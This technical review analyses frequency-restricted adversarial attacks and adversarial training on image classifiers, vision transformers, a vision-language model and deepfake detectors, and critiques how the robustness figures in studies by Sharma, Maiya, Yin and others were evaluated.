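The images had 299×299 pixels, which gives 89,401 DCT coefficients per colour channel. Each mask keeps about n × n of them, with n = 256, 128, 64 or 32. The most detailed results are for n = 128, which leaves 16,384 coefficients, or 18.3%. At that size the four masks work as follows:

- The low mask keeps the waves whose horizontal and vertical wave numbers are both among the lowest 128.
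- The high mask removes the waves whose wave numbers are both among the lowest 270 and keeps the rest.
- The middle mask removes equally many coefficients from both ends. This leaves the waves whose larger wave number lies between about 191 and 230.
- The random mask picks about 29 wave numbers and keeps every wave that has one of them in either direction. The researchers averaged its results over three draws.

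The low mask beat the other three in every comparison that Sharma and colleagues plotted, and the others generally did worse than the full-space attack. The smaller search space therefore does not explain by itself why low-frequency attacks work, since all four masks should then help about equally. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same pattern as the low mask, so the result does not depend on the DCT.

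The number of dimensions therefore can't explain the gains, as the linear model of query attacks also predicts.

### The attack and its targets

The attack was the momentum iterative method (MIM), which had won the attack side of the same competition. It is PGD without a random start and steps along a running average of past gradients instead of the latest one. With a single step, it is FGSM. The restricted version applies the mask to the perturbation at every step and again at the end.

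Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 images from the competition's development kit. Untargeted attacks had the competition's ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and took either one step or ten. Targeted attacks had a budget of 32/255 and took ten steps.

The undefended target was NasNet, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time. The defended one was an Inception-ResNet network with ensemble adversarial training, in which the training data include perturbations computed on other, fixed models. All four top teams had used this network, each with a different preprocessor in front:

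- a denoiser, trained so that the classifier responds to the cleaned image as it would to the original (the winning entry)
- random resizing and padding
- shearing, shifting, zooming and rotating the image
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

The teams had combined this network with other classifiers. Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of this network alone, so they tested the main components of the winning entries, not the complete systems.

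The paper doesn't state whether images that a model misclassified before the attack count as successes. If they do, they can account for only a few percentage points of the success rate on the adversarially trained network, because some transfer attacks had success rates below 6% there.

### White-box attacks

The table gives attack success rates for n = 128.

| | Adversarially trained: full-space | Adversarially trained: low-frequency | NasNet: full-space | NasNet: low-frequency |
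|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1 step | 11% | 43% | 49% | 42% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps | 96% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Targeted, 10 steps | 42% | 56% | 64% | 64% |

After one step, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies almost quadrupled the attack's success rate on the adversarially trained network. After ten untargeted steps, the full-space attack was two percentage points ahead. On NasNet, the undefended model, the low-frequency attack did worse than the full-space attack after one step and no better after ten. RBC Borealis, the research institute behind the paper, describes the NasNet result as "no tangible benefit".

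The one-step low-frequency attack did about equally well on both networks, but the one-step full-space attack, FGSM, had a success rate of 49% on one and 11% on the other, which was adversarially trained. Testing only with FGSM would therefore give the adversarially trained network a robust accuracy of 89%. Nine more full-space steps reduce that to 4%, so the first figure was at least 85 points too high. A longer full-space attack is enough to reveal this error without a low-frequency attack.

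A linear classifier could not produce the one-step result, because FGSM is already the best possible ℓ∞ attack on it. The gradient of the adversarially trained network's loss must therefore change direction considerably within a step of 16/255. The training is a plausible cause. Perturbations computed in one step on other models are fairly easy to resist, and a network can learn to resist them through a form of gradient masking, in which its own gradient becomes misleading at short range. A one-step perturbation computed on three ordinary models fooled this network on 12% of images, slightly more than the 11% for one computed from its own gradient, which is a common warning sign of gradient masking.

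In the targeted test, the low-frequency attack's success rate was still 14 percentage points higher than the full-space attack's after ten steps. If the low-frequency perturbations stayed within the budget, the full-space search failed to find successful perturbations that existed for at least 14% of images. Sharma and colleagues argue that a restriction only limits an attack once the full-space search has enough steps to succeed consistently. They did not run the targeted attack for more than ten steps, so they did not test this claim for targeted attacks.

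### Attacks on the preprocessors

The researchers computed perturbations on the adversarially trained network alone, then tested them on the same network with each preprocessor in front of it. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the classifier but ignores the defence. Each table cell shows the full-space success rate followed by the low-frequency rate.

| Preprocessor | Untargeted, 1 step | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 10 steps |
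|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% / 43% | 96% / 94% | 42% / 56% |
| Denoiser | 7.8% / 44% | 33% / 94% | 0% / 56% |
| Random resizing and padding | 6.9% / 29% | 38% / 77% | 0.1% / 6.1% |
| Shear, shift, zoom, rotation | 8.6% / 30% | 41% / 75% | 0% / 4.7% |
| Median smoothing | 29% / 38% | 46% / 91% | 0% / 33% |

The denoiser gave no protection against low-frequency perturbations. Like JPEG compression under the boundary attack, it removed fine-grained noise but let smooth changes through.

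In the ten-step untargeted tests, the full-space attack broke 96% of images on the bare network, so stopping the search too early does not explain its weaker results against the defences. Most of its perturbations depended on detail that the preprocessors removed or displaced. The defences therefore blocked the perturbations a standard attack finds but let others through. The network with the denoiser has 67% robust accuracy under the full-space attack and 6% under the low-frequency attack, so at least 61 points of the first figure are an evaluation artefact, again provided that the perturbations kept to the budget.

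Sharma and colleagues conclude that the four preprocessors add almost no robustness against low-frequency perturbations. This is too strong for the two that resize or move the image, which reduced the untargeted success rate from 94% to about 76% and the targeted rate from 56% to about 5%. Much of that protection might disappear under an attack that averages its gradients over the random transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did with other randomised defences, but this experiment did not include such an attack.

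Median smoothing raised the success rate of the one-step full-space attack from 11% to 29%. The filter itself causes some errors, but these can explain only part of the increase, because another attack succeeded only 8.4% of the time on the same defended model. The rest of the increase suggests that fine detail in the one-step perturbation made the attack less effective. Smoothing removed that detail and left a perturbation closer to the low-frequency one.

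### Transfer from other models

For the transfer tests, the attacker computed perturbations on a single ordinary model, a group of three ordinary models, a single adversarially trained model, or a group of three adversarially trained models. The table shows untargeted success after ten steps, with the full-space attack first and the low-frequency attack second. The last column is the average over the four preprocessors.

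| Source | NasNet | Adversarially trained network | The same network with a preprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 30% / 27% | 9% / 18% | 9.8% / 18.3% |
| Three ordinary models | 70% / 65% | 18% / 46% | 21.3% / 45.0% |
| One adversarially trained model | 7.9% / 39% | 7.8% / 37% | 6.8% / 35.5% |
| Three adversarially trained models | 19% / 62% | 13% / 60% | 13.2% / 57.0% |

Over all 20 pairs with a defended target, the restriction raised the average success rate from 12.6% to 39.2%. Targeted transfer to these models almost always failed, with average success rates of 0.02% and 1.6%.

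This setting is close to the competition's, where attackers had no access to the defences. The defences' good results therefore depended partly on which perturbations the attacking teams submitted.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gain to the target. They think adversarial training reduced weaknesses outside the low frequencies but hardly those within them, leaving defended models roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones. Attacks from adversarially trained sources support this, succeeding 60% of the time on the defended network and 62% on NasNet. With ordinary sources, however, attacks succeeded less often on the defended network (46%) than on the group of three (65%).

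The NasNet results also suggest that the source model matters. NasNet has no defence, yet restricting perturbations from the three adversarially trained models to low frequencies raised their success on it from 19% to 62%. The full-space perturbations from these sources transferred badly to every target, so much of their fine detail was probably specific to the source. Longer optimisation could make transfer worse. With a single adversarially trained source, the full-space attack's success on NasNet fell from 13% after one step to 7.9% after ten, while the low-frequency attack's rose from 22% to 39%. Between ordinary models, where full-space perturbations already transferred fairly well, the restriction slightly reduced success.

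### Whether the perturbations stayed within the budget

The conclusions about missed perturbations hold only if every low-frequency perturbation lies within the same ℓ∞ budget as the full-space ones. Sharma and colleagues state the limit for δ, the variable the attack optimises, but the model receives a masked version of δ, and they describe no clipping after the mask.

Masking can push values over the limit. If a step sets every value of δ to +16 or −16 brightness levels, removing the high frequencies makes the pattern overshoot near its edges, like the ripples around sharp edges in a compressed image. The masked values reach about 18.9 levels next to a long straight edge, and can reach about 22 where a horizontal and a vertical edge cross, as on a chessboard. If the result is not clipped, the nesting inequality does not apply.

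The overshoot is unlikely to explain the main pattern. It would also have helped the low-frequency attack on NasNet, which showed no gain, and the other masks can overshoot too. Masking also shortens the perturbation. If the masked gradient's values follow a bell curve, a one-step perturbation keeps between 80% and 100% of its ℓ2 length, whichever mask the attacker uses. Still, the 61-point figure for the denoiser is a proven minimum only if the final perturbations obeyed the limit. Reporting the largest value in each finished perturbation would show whether they did.

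### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

Perturbations of the same ℓ∞ size can look very different. Sharma and colleagues found that at 16/255 the low-frequency perturbations with n ≤ 128 were visible, but they judged the full-space ones imperceptible. The subjects of the images, such as a standing woman, remained recognisable.

The difference in visibility comes from how the pixel changes are arranged, since the low-frequency perturbation's ℓ2 norm is no larger. If each pixel in an 8×8 patch moves up or down by 16 levels at random, the patch's average brightness typically changes by only 2 levels. With n = 32, the highest remaining frequency has a period of about 19 pixels, so most of a patch can move in the same direction and its average can change by nearly the full 16 levels. From a normal viewing distance, people notice these shifts in average brightness much more easily than fine grain.

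The competition limited perturbations by their ℓ∞ size, so a low-frequency perturbation within 16/255 is a legitimate attack, and a defence that claims robustness at that budget has to withstand it. If the budget is instead meant to keep changes imperceptible, the comparison favours the low-frequency attacker, whose perturbations are easier to notice at the same ℓ∞ size. A fair comparison would reduce the low-frequency budget until both kinds of perturbation were equally hard to notice. The paper doesn't test this, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain.

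Full-space perturbations of this size are sometimes visible too. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that people judged image pairs different in 7% of cases at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

### One CIFAR-10 model, five mask sizes

Sharma and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using ten steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used 1,000 test images and changed only the size of the low-frequency mask. The transfer columns give results for perturbations computed on separately trained networks of the same design.

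| Mask size n | Share of dimensions | White-box success | Transfer from an adversarially trained model | Transfer from an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full space) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The white-box column is the paper's clearest example of an evaluation artefact. Reporting only the last row would give this network 73.5% robust accuracy, whereas the same network has 45.4% in the full space. The higher figure is correct for an attacker limited to those 48 dimensions, but it does not estimate robustness to every perturbation within 8/255.

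The network misclassifies 12.9% of test images without any attack, and the success rates appear to include these errors. If so, the white-box attack succeeded on about 48% of the correctly classified images in the full space and about 16% with the smallest mask. The restriction therefore removed about two thirds of the attack's successes, a larger share than the uncorrected rates imply. On the same assumption, perturbations from an ordinary model had almost no effect, because their 14.4% success rate is only 1.5 points above the error rate without an attack.

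Low frequencies gave no advantage here at any size. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small images, which lack the rich frequency spectrum of larger photographs, though the network had also received stronger adversarial training than the ImageNet network.

### Robust ImageNet models since 2019

Newer robust ImageNet models come from stronger adversarial training, and researchers test them with longer searches for adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with human judgements of images. All four were trained on three-step PGD perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives the models' accuracy on 1,000 images at the same budget. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks.

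| Model | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

These results are close to the best available. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 ImageNet models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust had 78.80% accuracy without an attack and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The 2017 network's 4% is not directly comparable, because the budget in that test was four times as large. But that network's measured robust accuracy fell by 85 points when the attack went from one step to ten, whereas replacing 100-step PGD with AutoAttack lowers the newer figures by only 1.6 to 4.3 points. There is therefore less reason to suspect that the attacks on the newer models missed many adversarial examples, although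 no attack can rule this out.

Restricting an attack to low frequencies may also help less against robust models. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found that perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ImageNet model contained more low-frequency energy than those from an ordinary one. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), PGD perturbations for an ordinary ViT-B/16 relied more on middle frequencies than those for a robust version. If full-space attacks on robust models already rely more on low frequencies, a low-frequency mask removes less that could mislead the search or hinder transfer.

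The available transfer results are consistent with this. On robust ImageNet models at 4/255, Kouni and colleagues measured an average transfer success of 32.1% for a PGD attack with a frequency mask and 30.9% for AutoAttack. This difference is far smaller than in the 2019 experiments, but the comparison is indirect because the mask does not confine the perturbation to low frequencies. A closer test would be to run all four of Sharma and colleagues' masks on a model such as Swin-L, using 100 steps and checking the budget after masking.

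Low-frequency perturbations do not always succeed more often than those in other bands. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD at 8/255 on 400 samples for vision-language models. The success rate was 81% in the full space, 79% when perturbations were restricted to low frequencies and 82% when they were restricted to high frequencies.

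## Attacking and training one frequency band at a time

Comparing low frequencies with the full space leaves most of the spectrum unexamined. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) therefore attacked image classifiers one frequency at a time. They found that the most vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset and on how the model was trained. They then used the same restricted attacks for adversarial training, and the resulting models resisted attacks at the frequencies used in training. This resistance is little evidence of robustness to other perturbations of the same size.

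### Attacks on single frequencies

Maiya and colleagues number 64 frequencies from lowest to highest, following JPEG's 8×8 blocks. If their transform works block by block as JPEG does, each frequency has 1/64 of the dimensions, or 48 of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. In that case, the number of dimensions can't explain differences between frequencies, as with the equal-dimension masks of Sharma and colleagues.

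Their attack, DCT-PGD, is PGD with one change: before each step, it removes all but the chosen frequencies from the gradient.

The researchers combined this with AutoAttack to avoid setting step sizes by hand. They tested ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64×64 images. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two, so the datasets can be compared on how robustness varies across frequencies, but not on overall robustness.

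On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary model, while low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies, and the way attack success varied with frequency stayed much the same.

Maiya and colleagues got a similar result when they calculated how strongly each frequency in a PGD perturbation affects the model's highest class score. The influential frequencies were high for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model but already low to middle for the ordinary TinyImageNet and ImageNet models, where adversarial training concentrated them further. The common belief that adversarial training shifts a model's sensitivity from high to low frequencies therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than the larger datasets.

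The difference from CIFAR-10 remained when Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and trained new models on them. This suggests that image size doesn't explain the difference, although Sharma and colleagues had attributed their own CIFAR-10 results to it. The difference also remained with another type of network, VGG-16.

How much a classifier needs the low frequencies depends on the dataset. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on images from which they had randomly deleted frequencies, then tested them on complete images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 model can apparently learn most of what it needs from finer detail, so an attacker has more to exploit in that detail.

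### How the sign step leaks out of the band

Under an ℓ∞ budget, DCT-PGD also perturbs frequencies outside the chosen ones. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that taking signs moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies, but they kept the step because AutoAttack uses it.

A single cosine wave shows how much escapes. Its sign is a square wave, which jumps between +1 and −1 and is itself a sum of cosines:

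sign(cos t) = (4/π) × [cos t − ⅓ cos 3t + ⅕ cos 5t − …].

The energy of a wave is its mean square, which for a cosine is half the squared amplitude. The square wave has a total energy of 1, of which (4/π)²/2 = 8/π², or about 81%, is at the original frequency. Another 9% is at three times that frequency, 3% is at five times, and the rest is at higher frequencies.

Taking the sign can move more energy out of the band in an image, where most waves vary both horizontally and vertically. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so about 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, of the energy stays. If a band contains many waves, their sum looks more like noise. When the values of that sum follow a bell curve, 2/π of the energy, or 64%, still lies along the masked gradient. The rest spreads over many frequencies, some of them inside the band.

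Energy can also leak downwards, because pixels cannot represent arbitrarily fast waves. In a row of eight pixels, the sign of the fastest wave, number 7, alternates from one pixel to the next. About 82% of this sign pattern's energy stays at wave 7, while 10% falls on wave 5, 5% on wave 3 and 3% on wave 1. An attack labelled high-frequency therefore contains some slow waves, and leakage in both directions makes the bands less distinct.

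Taking signs also strengthens the component at the chosen frequency. A pure cosine wave within an ℓ∞ budget of ε has an amplitude of at most ε. In the square wave, the same cosine has an amplitude of 4ε/π, or about 1.27ε, and the waves leaked into other frequencies cancel the excess at its peaks, which keeps the total within the budget. DCT-PGD can therefore apply more of the chosen frequency than an attack strictly confined to it.

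The perturbation still obeys the full-space budget, so the nesting inequality holds. The leak only makes it uncertain which frequencies caused an error.

Attacks with an ℓ2 budget have no leak. Maiya and colleagues repeated their gradient measurement with ℓ2 attacks and found the same differences between datasets. They do not report this check for the success of single-frequency attacks, where the leak matters more.

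Another remedy is to apply the mask after taking signs. *Same Answer, Different Representations* does this, then clips the result to the ℓ∞ budget. Clipping can move a little energy outside the band, but it changes only the values that exceed the limit.

### Where ordinary attacks put their energy

Other studies let an attack use the full space and then examine the perturbation it produced. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) did this with PGD on CIFAR-10. The perturbations had roughly equal energy at all frequencies when the attack targeted an ordinary model, but were mostly low-frequency when it targeted an adversarially trained one.

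A perturbation with an even spectrum can still seem high-frequency compared with a photograph, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues describe the perturbations for the ordinary model as evenly distributed in absolute terms but more high-frequency than natural images. Some of the disagreement in this literature is about whether to describe perturbations in absolute terms or relative to natural images.

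Yin and colleagues also tested each frequency without optimisation. They added one wave of ℓ2 length 4 to each CIFAR-10 image, with a random sign, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the model much more robust to high frequencies but slightly less robust to the lowest. The researchers concluded that removing high frequencies from the input should not stop an attacker, who would easily find errors at the remaining frequencies.

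In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) repeated the single-wave test on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with the same image size as CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 model was sensitive to both slow and fast waves, but their SVHN model was sensitive only to slow ones. This is consistent with the narrower spectrum of SVHN images, since house numbers consist of large, simple shapes.

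In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran 20 steps of PGD on ordinary models, split the perturbations by frequency and added each part to the images separately. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but the same 32×32 images, so image size can't explain why their results differ.

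### Convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models

The type of network also matters. A convolutional network builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates all the patches to one another. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared four convolutional networks with three transformers on CIFAR-10. They ran full-space attacks, blurred the attacked images with filters of different strengths, and measured accuracy. They then checked the pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

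For convolutional networks, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% as the filter let more frequencies through, then fell to zero when it let everything through. The low frequencies of the attacked images were almost harmless, so the attack's effect came from the middle and high frequencies. When only low frequencies remained, transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Low and middle frequencies caused much of the accuracy loss for transformers, as they did for adversarially trained convolutional networks.

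Chen and colleagues infer that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Their experiment doesn't support this, because the attacks didn't account for the filter. Even against these attacks, accuracy peaked at only about 40%. Attacks that searched the low frequencies defeated JPEG compression and the denoiser from the 2017 competition, both of which remove the same kind of detail as the filter.

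*Same Answer, Different Representations* did search within each frequency band when attacking the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B. The attacks succeeded about 80% of the time at 8/255, whether or not they were restricted to a band, and the model changed its answer on about 95% of the questions in each case.

These figures show that an attacker can succeed in either band, but they don't establish which is easier to attack. With 400 questions, each success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the three-point gap between the bands may be chance. The budget was also so large for this model that random noise alone changed about half of its answers in either band. Any difference between the bands would be easier to see at a budget where most attacks fail.

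### Why the high-frequency and low-frequency accounts disagree

The studies mostly measured different things:

| Study | What it measured | Ordinary models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Energy of PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 | Even across frequencies | Mostly low |
| Maiya and colleagues | Influence of each frequency on the top class score | High on CIFAR-10, low to middle on ImageNet | Lower than before training |
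| Huang and colleagues | Damage from each part of a PGD perturbation | High part stronger on CIFAR-10, low part on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | Mostly from the low part |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy on blurred adversarial images | Middle and high for convolutional networks, low and middle for transformers | Low and middle |
| *Same Answer, Different Representations* | Success of separate attacks in two bands | About equal | Not tested |

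Much of the evidence for the high-frequency account comes from ordinarily trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the combination that favours it most. Changing the training, the network or the dataset can shift the most damaging frequencies downwards. Huang and colleagues propose that white-box attacks find whichever frequencies a model is sensitive to, as one would expect of attacks that follow the gradient.

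The choice of norm affects how large a strictly confined perturbation can be in each band. An ℓ2 budget allows every wave the same length. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a constant shift can have an ℓ2 length of ε√n, but a single wave that varies both horizontally and vertically reaches only half that, because most of its values are below the peak. This gives the slowest changes an advantage of up to a factor of two. Taking signs removes the advantage by making every value ±ε, but it also leaks some of the perturbation into other bands.

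The choice of attack probably matters most. A full-space attack returns one of many perturbations that work, so the spectrum of that perturbation doesn't show which other frequencies could have worked. Only a search within a band can show how vulnerable the model is there, as the low-frequency attacks on the 2017 denoiser did.

Whether low-frequency perturbations are visible depends on the setting. Sharma and colleagues found them visible, whereas Maiya and colleagues found them imperceptible on larger images. But Maiya's team used a budget of 4/255 for these larger-image datasets, a quarter of the 16/255 used in the competition experiments.

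### Training against one band

Maiya and colleagues also adversarially trained models with perturbations confined to one frequency band. For each dataset, they trained four models, each on a quarter of the spectrum, and 64 models, each on a single frequency. They then attacked every model at every frequency. The results form a grid of training band against test band.

Robust accuracy was high when the training and attack bands matched. Models trained at middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained at low frequencies resisted a narrower range.

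The leak may explain part of this asymmetry. Fast waves in an 8×8 block vary in both directions, so taking signs can move up to a third of their energy to other frequencies. Many of the slowest waves vary in only one direction and lose at most 18%. Training at a high frequency may therefore expose a model to more of the other frequencies than training at a low one does. Repeating the grid with an ℓ2 budget would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

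A linear classifier shows why the diagonal cannot stand for robustness in general. Let w be its weights, w_V the part of w inside the training band V, and y the correct class, written as +1 or −1. The strongest perturbation in V with ℓ2 length ε reduces the score for the correct class from y(w·x + b) to

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w_V‖₂.

Training on these perturbations penalises large weights inside V but not outside it. The classifier can reduce the penalty by relying more on frequencies outside the band, which makes it easier to attack there.

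Suppose an image has a score of 2, and the weights have a length of 3 in the low frequencies and 4 in the high ones, for a total length of 5. The smallest perturbation that changes the classification has length 2/3 = 0.67 in the low band, 2/4 = 0.50 in the high band and 2/5 = 0.40 in the full space. Training against low-frequency attacks might change the weight lengths to 1 and 6 without changing the score. An attacker restricted to the low band now needs a perturbation of length 2, three times as long as before. In the full space, 0.33 is enough, so the classifier has become less robust overall.

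Xie and colleagues describe a related problem, negative transfer, in which training against one type of attack reduces robustness to another. They attribute it to incompatible gradients. An update that helps against smooth colour changes can undo progress against norm-bounded perturbations.

A model can have high robust accuracy in every band and still be vulnerable to a full-space attack. If the weights of a linear classifier have equal length at all 64 frequencies, an attack restricted to one frequency needs a perturbation eight times as long as a full-space attack does. With a budget of 1, an image at a distance of 0.2 from the decision boundary withstands all 64 single-frequency attacks, since each needs a length of 1.6. A full-space attack needs a length of only 0.2, spread across all the frequencies. Counting an image as broken if any band attack succeeds would still miss this weakness,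 so the evaluation also needs a full-space attack.

### Training with more weight on some frequencies

Maiya and colleagues also trained models on all frequencies with unequal perturbation budgets across frequencies, then tested them with ordinary PGD. The version that favoured low frequencies came closest to the robustness of standard adversarial training. The version that favoured high frequencies was more accurate without an attack, except on CIFAR-10.

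The comparison with standard training may not be fair. The formula gives the four frequency bands budgets of ε/4, ε/3, ε/2 and ε, which add up to 2.08ε. If the perturbations in all four bands change a pixel in the same direction and no later step clips their sum, the training perturbations are up to about twice as large as in the standard method. The two versions with unequal budgets can still be compared with each other, since both use the same four budgets in opposite order.

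A further experiment avoids the problem by weighting the low half of the spectrum by λ and the high half by 1 − λ. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy. But on ImageNet robustness fell steeply at λ = 0.9, and on CIFAR-10 it rose at first and then dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that a model needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most, but the two drops show that misjudging which frequencies those are can greatly reduce robustness.

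### The dispute over low-frequency training

In the grid, models trained on low-frequency attacks resisted low-frequency attacks. Maiya and colleagues present this result as a correction of Yin and colleagues, who they say claimed that training with low-frequency perturbations does not make a model robust at those frequencies.

The original experiment is compatible with this. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of artificial fog, which is mostly low-frequency. The resulting model was more robust to single low-frequency waves but worse at recognising foggy images. At the highest fog severity, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary model.

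Robustness to fog, however, did not improve. Besides its frequency spectrum, fog has a particular structure that lowers contrast and hides objects, which random noise of equal strength doesn't do. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can't easily disregard low-frequency patterns because natural images carry so much of their information at low frequencies. Training on the same frequencies as a threat therefore doesn't guarantee protection against it.

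Ordinary adversarial training has the same limit. Yin and colleagues cite results in which it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 86% to 55%. A strong contrast change is smooth, but it far exceeds the small perturbation budget used in training.

### Making a model ignore high frequencies

Training can also target frequencies without attacks. Bernhard and colleagues gave each network an image and a filtered copy, and penalised differences between its outputs for the two. Using a blurred copy discourages reliance on high frequencies, while using a copy with only fine detail encourages it. The table shows the highest robust accuracy they reached under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, about 8/255. Small ImageNet is their selection of ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

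| Dataset | Blurred copy only | Both copies |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The blurred copy helped only on SVHN, where the useful information is mostly in the low frequencies. On the other two datasets, attackers could still exploit what remained after blurring. Huang and colleagues used a stricter method on CIFAR-10, training a network only on blurred images, and also found that relying on low frequencies does not by itself make a model robust. Their network had 92% accuracy without an attack and 0.05% under PGD, compared with 82% and 52% for an adversarially trained network.

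The 41% on SVHN deserves some caution. It is the best result from several filter strengths, one of which gave 0%. Bernhard and colleagues checked for gradient masking but did not report attacks restricted to low frequencies. Such attacks would be a natural test for a network that has learned to rely on those frequencies.

Adding the penalty to adversarial training increased robustness. On SVHN, using both copies raised robust accuracy from 54% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the best setting that didn't lower clean accuracy raised robust accuracy from 55% to 60%. That setting used the copy with only fine detail, which had given no robustness without adversarial training. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had already biased the network towards low frequencies.

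### Deepfake detectors trained on one attack

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, January 2026) is a benchmark with a grid much like that of Maiya and colleagues, but with whole attacks in place of frequency bands. Serrano and colleagues retrained five detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated, on perturbations from PGD, FGSM or an attack called FPBA. All perturbations had an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. The table shows the attack success rate for two of the detectors, Xception first and UCF second.

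| Attack used in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% / 0.01% | 7.0% / 24.1% | 10.9% / 37.9% |
| FGSM | 53.8% / 51.8% | 0.05% / 0.3% | 35.9% / 41.8% |
| FPBA | 38.7% / 66.0% | 25.3% / 26.4% | 0.03% / 0.4% |

Since FPBA stands for "Frequency-based Post-train Bayesian Attack", the first row might suggest that PGD training leaves a weakness at certain frequencies. But FPBA does not restrict the perturbation to any frequencies. Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, designed it to transfer between detectors. Each step works as follows:

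1. Add a little random noise to the current image, apply the DCT, multiply every coefficient by a random number close to 1, and transform back.
2. Compute the gradient on the altered image, and average over several such alterations.
3. Add the ordinary gradient of the unaltered image.
4. Average the result over several small variations of the source model.
5. Take signs and move every pixel value by the step size, as in PGD.

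The random numbers change the image on which FPBA computes its gradient, but the final perturbation can still contain any frequency. FPBA is therefore a full-space attack with the same perturbation set as PGD.

The FGSM results also confirm that frequency is not the explanation. FGSM has no frequency component, and its average success rate on the original detectors was 72%, compared with 99.6% for PGD. Yet it beat PGD on all five PGD-trained detectors, with success rates from 7% to 43%.

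The near-zero figures have more to do with how Serrano and colleagues made the test images. They computed all the test perturbations on the original detectors, then tested the retrained detectors on the perturbed images. They call the attack white-box when the architectures match, but it never used the retrained detector's gradients, so it was a transfer attack from an earlier version of the same model.

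The retrained detectors may have learned to recognise the attack. On unattacked images, their average score for ranking manipulated images above real ones was 95.5%, which implies an error rate of at least 2% if both classes are equally common. On images attacked with PGD, the average error rate was 0.1%. The detectors thus seem to have been more accurate with the perturbation than without it, perhaps because its pattern indicates the correct class. Serrano and colleagues likewise conclude that the models learned the traces of one attack without becoming robust to others.

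All three attacks share a budget, so the FPBA results are lower bounds on the success rate possible within it. For the PGD-trained detectors, the PGD success rate is below the possible rate by at least 10.6 percentage points on Xception and 37.9 points on UCF. Their apparent robustness to PGD is largely an artefact of the evaluation.

Adding FGSM to PGD training did not reduce FPBA's average success rate, which was 35.7% against detectors trained on both attacks and 29.5% against those trained on PGD alone. Training on all three attacks reduced the average to 1.1%, but left no unfamiliar attack to test with. Running PGD on the retrained detectors' own gradients would be a more direct test.

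## A 2026 attack built on Gabor frames, with budgets matched by volume

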